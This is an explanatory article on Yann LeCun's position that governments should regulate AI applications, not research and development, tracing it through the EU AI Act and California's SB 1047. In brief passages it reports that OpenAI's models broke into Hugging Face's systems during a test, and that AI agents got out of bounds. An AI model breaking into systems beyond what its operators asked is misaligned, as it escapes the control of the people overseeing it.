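# Yann LeCun's slogan "regulate applications, not research and development"

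## What LeCun has said, and what his terms mean

"Regulate applications, not research and development" summarizes one position in the debate over how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Its supporters want legal duties to depend on what an AI product is for, and want governments to leave the scientists and engineers who develop the underlying technology alone. Opponents think the most capable AI models pose some dangers regardless of how they are used, and want duties on the companies that make those models. Legislators in the European Union and California have had to take a side.

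Yann LeCun is the position's best-known advocate. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for the neural-network research behind today's AI. He was chief AI scientist at Meta until the end of 2025, and *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which he founded.

### One model, two products

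Llama 2 is a general-purpose language model that Meta released in 2023. Meta trained it on a very large body of text, and it can translate, summarise, write code or answer questions. In the debates of 2023, people mostly called this kind of model a "foundation model". If one company uses Llama 2 to run a chat website and another puts it inside a medical device that talks to patients, those two products are applications, each with a particular purpose. The two companies are downstream developers, because they build on a model that somebody else made. The computer scientist Andrew Ng used these two examples in *Keep Open Source Free!* (Ng, 2023) to explain the distinction between a model and its applications, which he said he and LeCun had both been drawing.

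A law can regulate either the application or the model. An application-level rule depends on the use, so the medical device might need a safety review, while the chat site might only have to tell visitors that they are talking to a machine. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) describes how regulators used such rules for years before ChatGPT, applying sector-specific frameworks to predictive systems in employment, credit, housing and public benefits. A program that scores loan applications does one job, so it hardly matters whether the law addresses the program or the lending. It matters much more for Llama 2, which has many uses. A model-level rule would apply to Meta whatever the two companies went on to build. For instance, Meta might have to test the model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

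Llama 2 is also an open-weight model, which LeCun usually calls "open source", a term borrowed from ordinary software. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. Anyone can download Llama 2's weights, run the model on their own machines and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send the model questions.

Legislators who write model-level rules usually want to exempt small models, so they need a cut-off. The usual cut-off is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the duties apply. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives reporting and evaluations as examples of such duties. Legislators use computation as the measure because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. In practice, a high threshold singles out frontier models, the ones at or near the highest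 capability of their time.

LeCun has mocked the idea of a compute threshold. In the autumn of 2023 he recalled an export control on computers faster than one gigaflop, a billion calculations a second, which applied to Sony's PlayStation 2 when it came out in 2000. The comparison is a little off, since that control limited a machine's speed, while a compute threshold counts all the calculations used to train a model. Still, both are fixed limits that hardware overtakes as it improves.

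### The record from 2021 to 2023

LeCun has worded the position differently almost every time he has stated it. In June 2021, well before ChatGPT was released, the news agency AFP reported his view that regulation should address a "particular application rather than a technology".

His most formal statement of the period does not distinguish applications from research and development. LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, told the US Senate's intelligence committee on 19 September that Meta would welcome work with regulators on "appropriate transparency requirements, red teaming standards, and safety mitigations". Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. A model's developer is the obvious party to do that, so the offer comes close to inviting rules on models themselves. He also wrote that openness "doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced".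 The testimony is limited evidence of his own position, though, because he was appearing for Meta, most of the recommendations use "we" to mean the company, and he noted that his job there did not involve developing policies.

A month later he was blunter, telling the Financial Times in an interview of 19 October that "regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive". PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* summarised the interview. He said the leading companies asking for rules wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". Regulatory capture happens when established firms shape rules to keep competitors out. He compared the proposals to regulating aviation before modern airplanes existed, and said the debate about AI destroying humanity was premature until somebody had a design that could rival a cat at learning.

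The airplane comparison is an argument about timing, so a rule that would be premature in 2023 might be appropriate in 2026 or 2030. The claim that research is the wrong thing to regulate doesn't depend on the date. LeCun combined the two arguments in that interview, but they have to be considered separately to judge whether later progress in AI should have changed his mind.

LeCun came closest to the slogan in his posts on X that autumn. When someone compared compute thresholds to judging software by its number of lines of code, he replied, "Regulate end product deployments," and added that governments should not regulate research and development with an arbitrary threshold of compute or model size. The posts are in a dataset on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. The dataset gives no dates, but neighbouring posts are about the Financial Times interview and President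 Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, which places them around late October.

Another user wrote the best-known version of the slogan, "Regulate applications of AI, not general/foundational model research," and claimed to have said so for years. LeCun replied, "Yup. I've said that for years too." The dataset does not identify the user and shows only that the post quoted Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. The 2021 AFP report supports LeCun's claim that he had been saying this for years.

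Press reports from the time match the posts. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* describes a long post to Hinton, Bengio and another AI scientist, Stuart Russell, in which LeCun favoured regulating products and argued that regulating open research and development would hand control of AI to a few companies. According to The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (5 December 2023), he worried that talk of doomsday was strengthening the case of people who wanted to ban open-source research and development. He later applied the distinction to the EU's AI Act, with remarks in December 2023 and May 2024, and to SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models.

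### He does not reject all regulation

LeCun objected to regulating AI research and development. This is easily mistaken for opposition to all AI regulation, and some journalists made that mistake. TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*, an account of an interview he gave to WIRED in 2023, says of regulation, "He's basically arguing against it." But the same passage reports him saying that companies using AI in an industry must obey that industry's existing rules, with pharmaceuticals as the example.

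He had been asking for restrictions since at least 2021, when he wanted strict privacy rules on face recognition in public places. These would be application-level rules, because they would apply to whoever uses the cameras and not to scientists working on image recognition, including LeCun, who made his name with a method for recognising images. In the autumn of 2023 he wrote "I am not anti-regulation", and that regulating the deployment of products "is useful to guarantee safety". Around the same time he praised a reply to the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and remarked that one can believe in technological progress while knowing that markets need regulation.

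He bears some of the blame for the misreading. In the Hugging Face dataset, the "not anti-regulation" post directly follows one in which he endorsed, with the words "Simple truths", someone's claim that slowing AI innovation with regulation would "only have negative consequences". A reader who saw only the earlier post would naturally conclude that he opposed AI regulation. He has also said far more about which rules would do harm than about which new ones he would like. When he does support regulation, he mostly points to existing laws, except on face recognition.

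### Where a released model fits

LeCun has used or endorsed several terms for what he wants governments to leave unregulated. He called it "a technology" in 2021 and "research and development" in the Financial Times, while a post he endorsed used "general/foundational model research". In November 2023 the French company Mistral AI set out its objections to the EU's draft law, which LeCun summarized in a later batch of posts on Hugging Face as "regulate products, don't regulate technology". Willison (2023) quotes Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, under the date 16 November: "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." When LeCun's New York University colleague Julian Togelius wrote against regulating AI "on a technical level", LeCun recommended the piece as an argument against regulating "AI R&D (as opposed to products)", apparently seeing no difference between the two.

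Llama 2 illustrates the difference between "technology" and "research." Meta first tries out a new training method on a small model, which is clearly research. It then trains the full-sized model, which is development. Next it publishes the weights, so a very large number of people outside Meta can run the model. Only after that does a company use the model to build an application, such as a medical device. "Technology" covers every step before the device, while "research" covers the first and perhaps the second. Releasing the weights is neither pure research nor a single application, and most disputes over model-level rules have been about models that a developer has released or is about to release.

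Meta's managers treated release as a separate decision from research. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun has described weekly arguments among the company's leaders over whether Llama 2 should be open, with himself and the technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, pressing for it until Mark Zuckerberg agreed. In a 2023 post, LeCun wrote that interest in the first Llama had convinced them that the benefits of an open release would "overwhelmingly outweigh the risks". A government could ask to check such a judgment about releasing a finished model without wanting any say over what Meta's scientists study.

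LeCun would probably answer that release is part of research. He has argued that AI advanced so quickly because people freely exchanged ideas, publications, datasets and code, and a scientist who may train a model but not show it to anyone loses a real part of that exchange. This argument is strong for a university group that publishes a model for others to examine. It is much weaker for a company that releases a model to millions of customers, and it fails for a closed model because outsiders cannot examine it.

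He sometimes uses "research and development" as if it included releasing models. In November 2023 he noted that capable open models were appearing around the world and asked, "Does anyone believe regulating AI R&D can be effective?" The makers of those models had already finished and published them. Yet in the "not anti-regulation" post he treated the two separately, objecting on one line to regulating research and development and on the next to "regulations that would make open source AI illegal or difficult". The second objection needs its own reasons, because a country could leave research and development unregulated and still restrict the release of models.

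### From research to access

By 2026 the second objection had become the main one. In a keynote at UN Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), LeCun argued against people who think AI is intrinsically dangerous and want to regulate access to it for fear of cyberattacks or recipes for biological weapons. He called those dangers "very widely overstated". He said limiting access for security reasons was like limiting the printing press in the 15th century, and "akin to medieval obscurantism".

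LeCun was worried about who would control information. He argued that people will soon get nearly everything they read through AI assistants, and that culture and democracy will suffer if a handful of American and Chinese companies own the assistants. He proposed openly available models that each country can adapt. He has a stake in this as chief science adviser to Project Tapestry. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) describes the project as an effort to train a large shared model on data that stays in its home country. LeCun had raised the same theme in November 2023, when he brought up communist Romania, where owning a typewriter required a licence.

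In June 2026, at the VivaTech fair in Paris, LeCun criticized the US government for barring foreigners from Fable and Mythos 5, two advanced models from the American company Anthropic. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). His old slogan fits this case badly. Anthropic's models are closed, so open source was not at stake, and a ban on foreign customers stops no research at Anthropic. If anything, the ban regulates the deployment of a product, the kind of rule he had called useful in 2023. His objection needs the further premise that access to AI is access to knowledge, which he supports by comparing AI to the printing press.

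His remarks in Seoul on 12 October were closer to the original idea. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, had raised the possibility of slowing AI development. LeCun opposed this, and a rule that slowed development would regulate research and development. He also called an AI takeover science fiction. He said that developers can tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that AI improves gradually, field by field, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. Less than two weeks earlier, he had told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had "zero concerns" about the year's incidents of AI agents getting out of bounds.

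According to a Korean report, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he added that developing AI is safer than building jets, provided that proper safety standards are in place. The comparison is an odd one for him to make, because aviation authorities approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers. He had used aviation in 2023 to argue that rules on AI would come too early, and was now using it to argue that development is safe once it has standards. The report does not record who he thought should set the standards or whether they should be law.

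On 22 November LeCun returned to open models, accusing Amodei in a post on X of "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" ever since GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in 2019 when Amodei worked there. Anthropic denies that it ever sought a ban, Faisal (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*. LeCun was responding to a video more than three years old, from a Senate hearing of 25 July 2023, according to 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese account of the quarrel. In the video, Amodei told the senators that a company that keeps control of its model can monitor how people use it and cut off a user, but can do neither once the model is released openly.

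## The case for regulating only applications, and its use against the EU AI Act

LeCun has argued mostly in posts and interviews, and other people have set out the reasoning more fully. The several arguments each depend on their own assumption, so a reader may well accept one and reject another.

### Five arguments for leaving models alone

The most basic argument is that harm depends on use. Llama 2 can do far more damage in a medical device than on a chat website, and a regulator who examines only the model can't know how it will be used. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued that the creator of a model can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it, any more than the developer of a web browser or a calculator can (quoted in Willison 2024). He wanted regulators to concentrate on high-risk uses in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice.

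Regulating only applications assumes that a regulator can find the dangerous use and stop it. That is reasonable for a hospital or a bank, which has a known address and a licence that can be revoked, but much less so for someone writing malware at home, who is already breaking the law and won't report to a regulator.

A related argument is that medicine, cars and finance already have their own laws, and regulators who know how products in their field fail. In CNN's *Big Tech execs say Europe's new AI law could harm innovation*, from May 2024, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, contrasted AI in health care and financial services with AI that summarises meetings. Where mistakes matter, he wanted regulators to manage the risk "uniquely for that particular area". This is difficult for products that don't belong to one area, such as a chatbot that can give medical, legal and financial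 advice.

Julian Togelius made a more political argument in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* (2023). He argued that governments can control nuclear weapons because making them takes uranium, special centrifuges, billions of dollars and thousands of people, whereas AI mostly relies on multiplying large matrices, which any computer can do. If a government restricts models above a certain size, in his view, researchers will find another route, perhaps many small models that communicate, or a system that keeps its knowledge in ordinary databases. An effective rule would therefore have to cover almost any computation, and enforcing it would require monitoring what people do on their own laptops and phones. He concluded that "freedom of speech includes freedom to compute", and that governments should regulate products according to what those products are meant to do.

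Togelius's argument is a good one against trying to control everyone who does AI research, but it assumes that a dangerous model could come from a personal computer. The largest training runs would take a home computer more than a thousand years, and a company that attempts one needs the kind of money and staff that Togelius himself says make nuclear programmes easy to track. He could reply that better methods will reduce the computation needed. If they do, a compute threshold will miss more and more capable models, which is a reason to doubt that it will work for long, but it doesn't follow that governments would respond by monitoring everyone's personal computers.

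Another argument is that documentation and lawyers cost a start-up nearly as much as they cost Google, so the same rule burdens the start-up far more. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had since joined Mistral, warned that the AI Act could kill the company, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. This argument leads easily to LeCun's charge of regulatory capture, since a large firm may welcome a rule that hurts its rivals more. But it is weaker than its supporters want, because application-level rules also have fixed costs, and many of the companies that build applications are small. A compute threshold also exempts any developer who can't afford an enormous training run.

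LeCun cares most about preventing a few companies from controlling information, and he thinks open-weight models can do this. In late 2023, in posts collected on Hugging Face, he passed on a claim by the United Arab Emirates' AI minister that the Ottoman ban on printing in 1515 led to the empire's decline. LeCun's argument counts against a model-level rule only if the rule would stop developers from releasing weights. Requiring them to publish a summary of the training data wouldn't stop them, but holding them responsible for whatever other people do with the weights might.

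### The fight over foundation models in Brussels

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, was close to what LeCun wanted because it classified AI by use. The final law still does this. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, and a "high-risk" category that includes software for sorting CVs, scoring exams and assessing credit. Most other uses face few duties or none. Andrew Ng, who shared LeCun's view, praised this part of the law in *Keep Open Source Free!* and objected only to the rules legislators had added for models.

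They added it because a system with no specific purpose could not count as high-risk under the draft. As the Mozilla Foundation pointed out, this effectively exempted the developers of general-purpose models from several of the draft's requirements. By autumn 2023, negotiators for the European Parliament and the national governments were working on a compromise with stricter duties for the most powerful models.

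Arthur Mensch of Mistral attacked the idea on 16 November. In the statement that Willison quotes, he compared language models to C, a general-purpose programming language. Criminals write malware in C, and governments respond by banning malware and strengthening networks rather than regulating the language. Mensch wrote that models are just a more abstract way to program a computer and that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework".

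The comparison between a model and C supports the point about responsibility, because the people who designed C can't follow every program written in it, and Mistral can't follow every copy of an open-weight model. It works badly for behaviour, because a trained model already contains a good deal of the knowledge that a programmer has to supply in C. Sifted reported, for example, that Mistral's first model would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which Llama 2 and ChatGPT refused to do. Mensch said this "was not a mistake".

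Two days after his statement, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. Its central claim was that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, argued on economic grounds that Europe had to regulate applications and not technology "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide".

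Even the three governments that adopted the slogan wanted some rules for models, though weak ones. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct, under which developers would publish a "model card" describing each model's capabilities and limits. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* adds that developers would publish the results of bias studies, and that penalties could follow only after repeated breaches. These duties would fall on a model's developer, whatever the model was later used for.

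The deal that the negotiators reached in December kept binding duties on models. LeCun wrote "Kudos" to the three governments for not giving up on open-source models. He also shared an assessment by Togelius, who thought the result was less bad than feared because the Act seemed to require no licence for foundation models and permitted open-source distribution. But shortly afterwards LeCun wrote that "it's not over yet", and that regulating foundation models was a bad idea "added late in the text".

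### The burden on downstream developers

Supporters of regulating models had a reply that didn't depend on fear of superintelligence. If the law puts no duty on a model's developer, they argued, a small company that builds on the model has to vouch for things it can't check. For example, if the company builds a medical device on a closed model, Articles 10 and 15 of the Act make it answer for the device's data, accuracy and robustness, even though it has never seen the model's training data and can't inspect the model.

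According to the Mozilla Foundation, a group of researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, Mozilla and elsewhere argued earlier in 2023 that some risks start with the original developer's choice of data and design, and that nobody can fix these effectively at the application stage. Their argument had 57 supporting signatures. One of the group, Irene Solaiman, worked at Hugging Face, so not everyone in the open-source world agreed with LeCun. The researchers also objected to developers using a standard legal disclaimer to pass all responsibility to their customers, and warned that a law endorsing narrow methods of evaluating models would produce a box-ticking exercise.

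Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) responded to the French government's economic worries in *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle*, a Le Monde article with eleven other signatories. They thought exempting models would hurt European industry, because European manufacturers would be liable for unreliable models while the models' makers would not be. They defended the Parliament's version of the Act, which required full documentation for companies further down the chain and tests by independent experts before a model went on sale. They argued that compliance would show customers they could trust a young European developer such as Mistral.

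Economists would call the model's developer the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Verfassungsblog published this version of the argument on 13 December 2023: it is better to fix an error once in the model than a thousand times in the products built on it.

This is the most awkward reply for LeCun, since it starts from his own premise. If governments are to regulate medical devices and hiring tools, the companies that make them need information that only the model's developer has. The reply supports a duty to document and share information, but it gives little reason to single out the largest models. It is also weaker for open-weight models, because downstream developers can examine and modify them, although the weights alone don't reveal the training data.

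### Were the model rules "added late"?

In *Meta's Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act* (2023), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of LeCun, called LeCun's phrase a "flagrant lie". He dated the first model rules to mid-May 2022 and traced them to the French government, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council, the body that represents the member states. That was thirteen months after the Commission's draft, half a year before ChatGPT and nineteen months before the deal. It also means that Macron's government started the model rules that LeCun praised it for fighting.

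The other dates mostly support Marcus. The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and the Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. But LeCun has some support too. According to Bengio and colleagues, the Council's 2022 text dealt with general-purpose *systems*, and only the Parliament's June 2023 version spelled out duties for the developers of foundation models. Marcus treats the two as the same. LeCun can fairly complain that the rules were added after the original design. His wording was misleading because nobody slipped them in at the last minute, but calling it a "lie" is too strong.

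### What the Act requires of models

The Act sets basic duties for general-purpose models and heavier ones for models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. It presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest, as a rough test, that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

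| Duty on the developer | Below 10²⁵, closed or restricted licence | Below 10²⁵, free and open licence | Above 10²⁵, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to downstream developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure it against attack | No | No | Yes |

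A model above the upper threshold is presumed to be among the most advanced, but its developer can contest this, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as one of the most advanced. These duties mostly do not apply to companies that adapt someone else's model. The Commission treats them as the developer of a new model only if they use more than about a third of the original training computation, and it expects few to do so at present.

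The Act relaxes its rules for open models only if their licences let anyone use, modify and redistribute them. The Commission rules out licences that demand extra permission once a product passes a certain number of users. Llama 2, which LeCun presented as open source, would not count as open source under the Act because Meta's licence has such a clause, set at 700 million monthly users.

### Does the Act regulate research and development?

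In May 2024, the week the Act got its final approval, LeCun told CNN that it contains clauses that "do regulate research and development". The research exemptions in Article 2 appear to conflict with that claim. According to Recital 25, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, and its rules should not apply to commercial research and development before a product or model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model likewise leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

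Developers of the largest models can have duties under the Act before training ends. In its guidelines, the European Commission considers that a model's life begins at the start of its main training run, and it expects the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks continuously from then on. A developer should estimate the total computation before the run starts. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, possibly long before training ends. The guidelines came out a year after LeCun's remark and don't bind the courts, but the duty to notify was already in the Act. The Commission also counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a service it sells, so keeping a model in-house doesn't always exempt it.

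So LeCun was wrong about research and partly right about development. These provisions place no duties on a university group that trains a model to study it. A company preparing a frontier model for sale has duties before release, but they are modest. The notification consists mainly of a computation estimate and an explanation of the method, and the company doesn't need permission to train. The Commission also excludes from the estimate any computation spent on exploratory research that only teaches the developer better techniques.

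### The position in December 2026

The Act's duties for model developers have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models has only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

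Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In November 2023 LeCun described the dispute as open source against closed AI and named Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Hugging Face, Meta and IBM on the open side, according to Hugging Face's collection of his posts. Mistral, Aleph Alpha and IBM have since signed the code. In March 2025 Mensch still thought the Act premature and too focused on technology, but he called it "in a workable state", according to Bertuzzi (2025).

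Meta has not signed the code. Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers". He also said that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. That second objection differs from LeCun's view that the law shouldn't cover models at all. Meta must still obey the Act, and the Commission has warned that companies that don't sign the code may get more requests for information.

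The EU has delayed the rules that LeCun's side mostly accepted, those on high-risk applications. In July 2026 it adopted an amending law, the AI Omnibus. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit tools, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products such as medical devices, Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives a date of August 2028. Some application-level rules did go ahead, including the bans on certain practices and a duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. But the EU can already fine a model's developer for poor documentation, while most of its rules for a hiring tool built on that model do not apply until December 2027.

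The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes this to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Legislators had not come to prefer model rules. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, Yicai reported. Rules on applications need standards for many kinds of product and inspectors in 27 countries, whereas the model rules need one office in Brussels and cover far fewer companies. In Europe, the application rules have been harder to put into practice than the model rules, although application-only regulation is sometimes presented as the lighter option.

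The Omnibus also made a concession to the argument from sector law by letting the Commission limit duties in the AI Act where a matching product-safety law already protects people equally well. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and that ban has been in force since 2 December 2026. Legislators wrote that the ban should not stop anyone from developing the underlying technical capability, which is consistent with LeCun's slogan. But their examples of adequate safeguards include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. A company that rents a closed model for its image app can't clean that model's training data, so its compliance with a rule about use will depend partly on what the model's developer did.

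## The case for rules on models, and the dispute over California's SB 1047

Supporters of model-level rules think some dangers are present in every application built on a model, or arise before any application exists. In their view, these dangers would remain even if model developers gave downstream companies all the help they needed to obey rules about use.

### Dangers that an application-level rule would miss

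Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made part of this case in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca. He expected a single system to help discover drugs, hack into computers on its own and help someone develop a dangerous biological compound, and he thought sector-specific liability rules would suit such a system poorly. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen wants much the same ability that a drug company pays for, but no medicines regulator oversees that person.

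Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who wrote SB 1047, gave his evidence for such abilities in a letter to a member of Congress, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024). He quoted an expert who had tested one model intensively and found that such tools had become "quite good" within a year. He also cited Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create new pathogens. This evidence is thin, because it consists of press quotations from two experts, one of which is a forecast. But Wiener could add that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named weapons of this kind as a possible threat from their own models.

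If the ability is in the model, the developer is the obvious one to test for it. Meta has a new model before anyone else does, can examine it with its safeguards switched off, and can retrain it if the results are bad. The largest developers had already promised the White House to do this testing, and later promised it again at a summit in Seoul. Wiener wanted to make the promise enforceable. "We don't exactly know what the companies are doing," he told Semafor in February 2024, adding that people had worried about inadequate safety protocols at one large corporation he didn't name.

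LeCun's fellow Turing Award winners took Wiener's side. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argued that voluntary promises are not enough when companies have "such massive incentives to do otherwise". They said that industry and governments had made aviation safe together, and that self-regulation at Boeing had gone horribly wrong. A year earlier, LeCun had used aviation to argue that rules on AI would come too soon.

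Open-weight models pose a special problem because nobody can undo their release. A regulator can recall a faulty medical device, but if someone discovers a dangerous ability in an open-weight model a month after release, copies are already on machines the developer doesn't know about. Any useful check therefore has to come before release, when there may be no application to regulate.

Some harms don't require a model to be released. A thief can steal the weights, a company can use a model internally, or a model can do something its operators never asked for, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. An application-level rule has nothing to apply to in these cases. This seems the hardest argument for LeCun to answer while keeping to his slogan, but it depends heavily on how capable the models are, which he disputed. According to VentureBeat, he said in September 2024 that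 many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI could soon do, which he blamed on inexperience and naïveté about how difficult the next steps would be.

Bengio and Hinton responded to that kind of scepticism in their letter, writing that if the risks are science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for reducing them. But a company could still object, because it has to pay its auditors and lawyers whether or not a catastrophe ever comes.

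### What SB 1047 required

Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill the following February, and the legislature passed it at the end of August 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and cost more than $100 million in computation. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, meaning training it further on new data, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computation thresholds but not the dollar minimums. In June 2024 Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME that no existing system would qualify.

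Suppose Meta had planned a new Llama that exceeded both limits. Before starting to train it, Meta would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol describing how it would test for catastrophic risks and when it would order a shutdown. Meta would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and put senior staff in charge of following it.

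Meta would then have had to test whether the finished model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The tests would have had to come before any release and before any use other than training and evaluation, including commercial use inside the company. Meta would also have had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, but it would not have needed a licence or anyone's permission. It would have had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year.

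The bill set a high bar for critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable gravity

SB 1047 excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so Meta would not have breached it if one of its models had repeated a public chemistry textbook.

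Only the Attorney General could sue a developer over these safety duties. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the training computation, and 30% for later violations. If that computation cost $150 million, the maximum would be $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also seek damages, and the final text allowed the office to seek an injunction over a violation that had harmed nobody, although Wiener had told critics in July that a suit would be possible only after a catastrophe.

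Bengio (2024) praised the bill because it relied on developers' own assessments of risk and would not burden smaller companies. He also wrote that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework", which is hard to reconcile with his praise for self-assessment. The audit requirement partly resolves this, but an auditor would mainly have checked whether Meta followed a protocol it had written itself.

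### LeCun's charges and Ng's electric motor

In June 2024 LeCun asked whether SB 1047 would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". He warned that start-ups and university researchers who work on large models depend on open-source AI. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) quotes him as writing, "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die." On 12 July he posted that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI" and slow or stop innovation (Fortune, 2024).

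In the July post, LeCun praised an "excellent argument" by Andrew Ng, probably the letter that opened an issue of Ng's newsletter, *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance*. In the letter, Ng repeated his view that the bill made the mistake of regulating AI technology instead of applications, and described how it would hurt open source.

Ng had used an electric motor to explain the mistake in an earlier letter, *Blenders Versus Bombs*. The same motor can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made the motor's manufacturer liable for every harmful use, he argued, manufacturers would close down or make motors too small to be useful. That might reduce the number of guided bombs, but it would also deprive people of blenders and dialysis machines. Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor,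 so Ng wanted regulators to examine the blender. He credited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with the principle that safety is a property of applications, not models.

Wiener replied that component manufacturers are already liable. Discussing a similar comparison with car engines in an interview with Piper (2024), he said that a crash victim can sue the engine's maker if the engine's design contributed to the crash and the victim can prove negligence. He said the same law already applied to AI developers, and was much broader than his bill because anyone could use it. Ramakrishnan supports the point that existing law applies to AI developers in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, which argues that tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, is for now the main law governing the development of the most advanced AI.

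This answers Ng's claim about liability better than his claim about safety. SB 1047 would have punished a failure to take reasonable care, not every harmful use of a model, so the imaginary motor law is much harsher than the bill. But a motor company isn't normally negligent because a stranger builds a bomb, and the bill did expect developers to guard against misuse by strangers. How much the component contributes to the harm matters more. A motor doesn't help its buyer design explosives, but a model might supply the knowledge that the bomb-maker lacks. If it does, examining the model can reveal something about safety that examining any one application would not.

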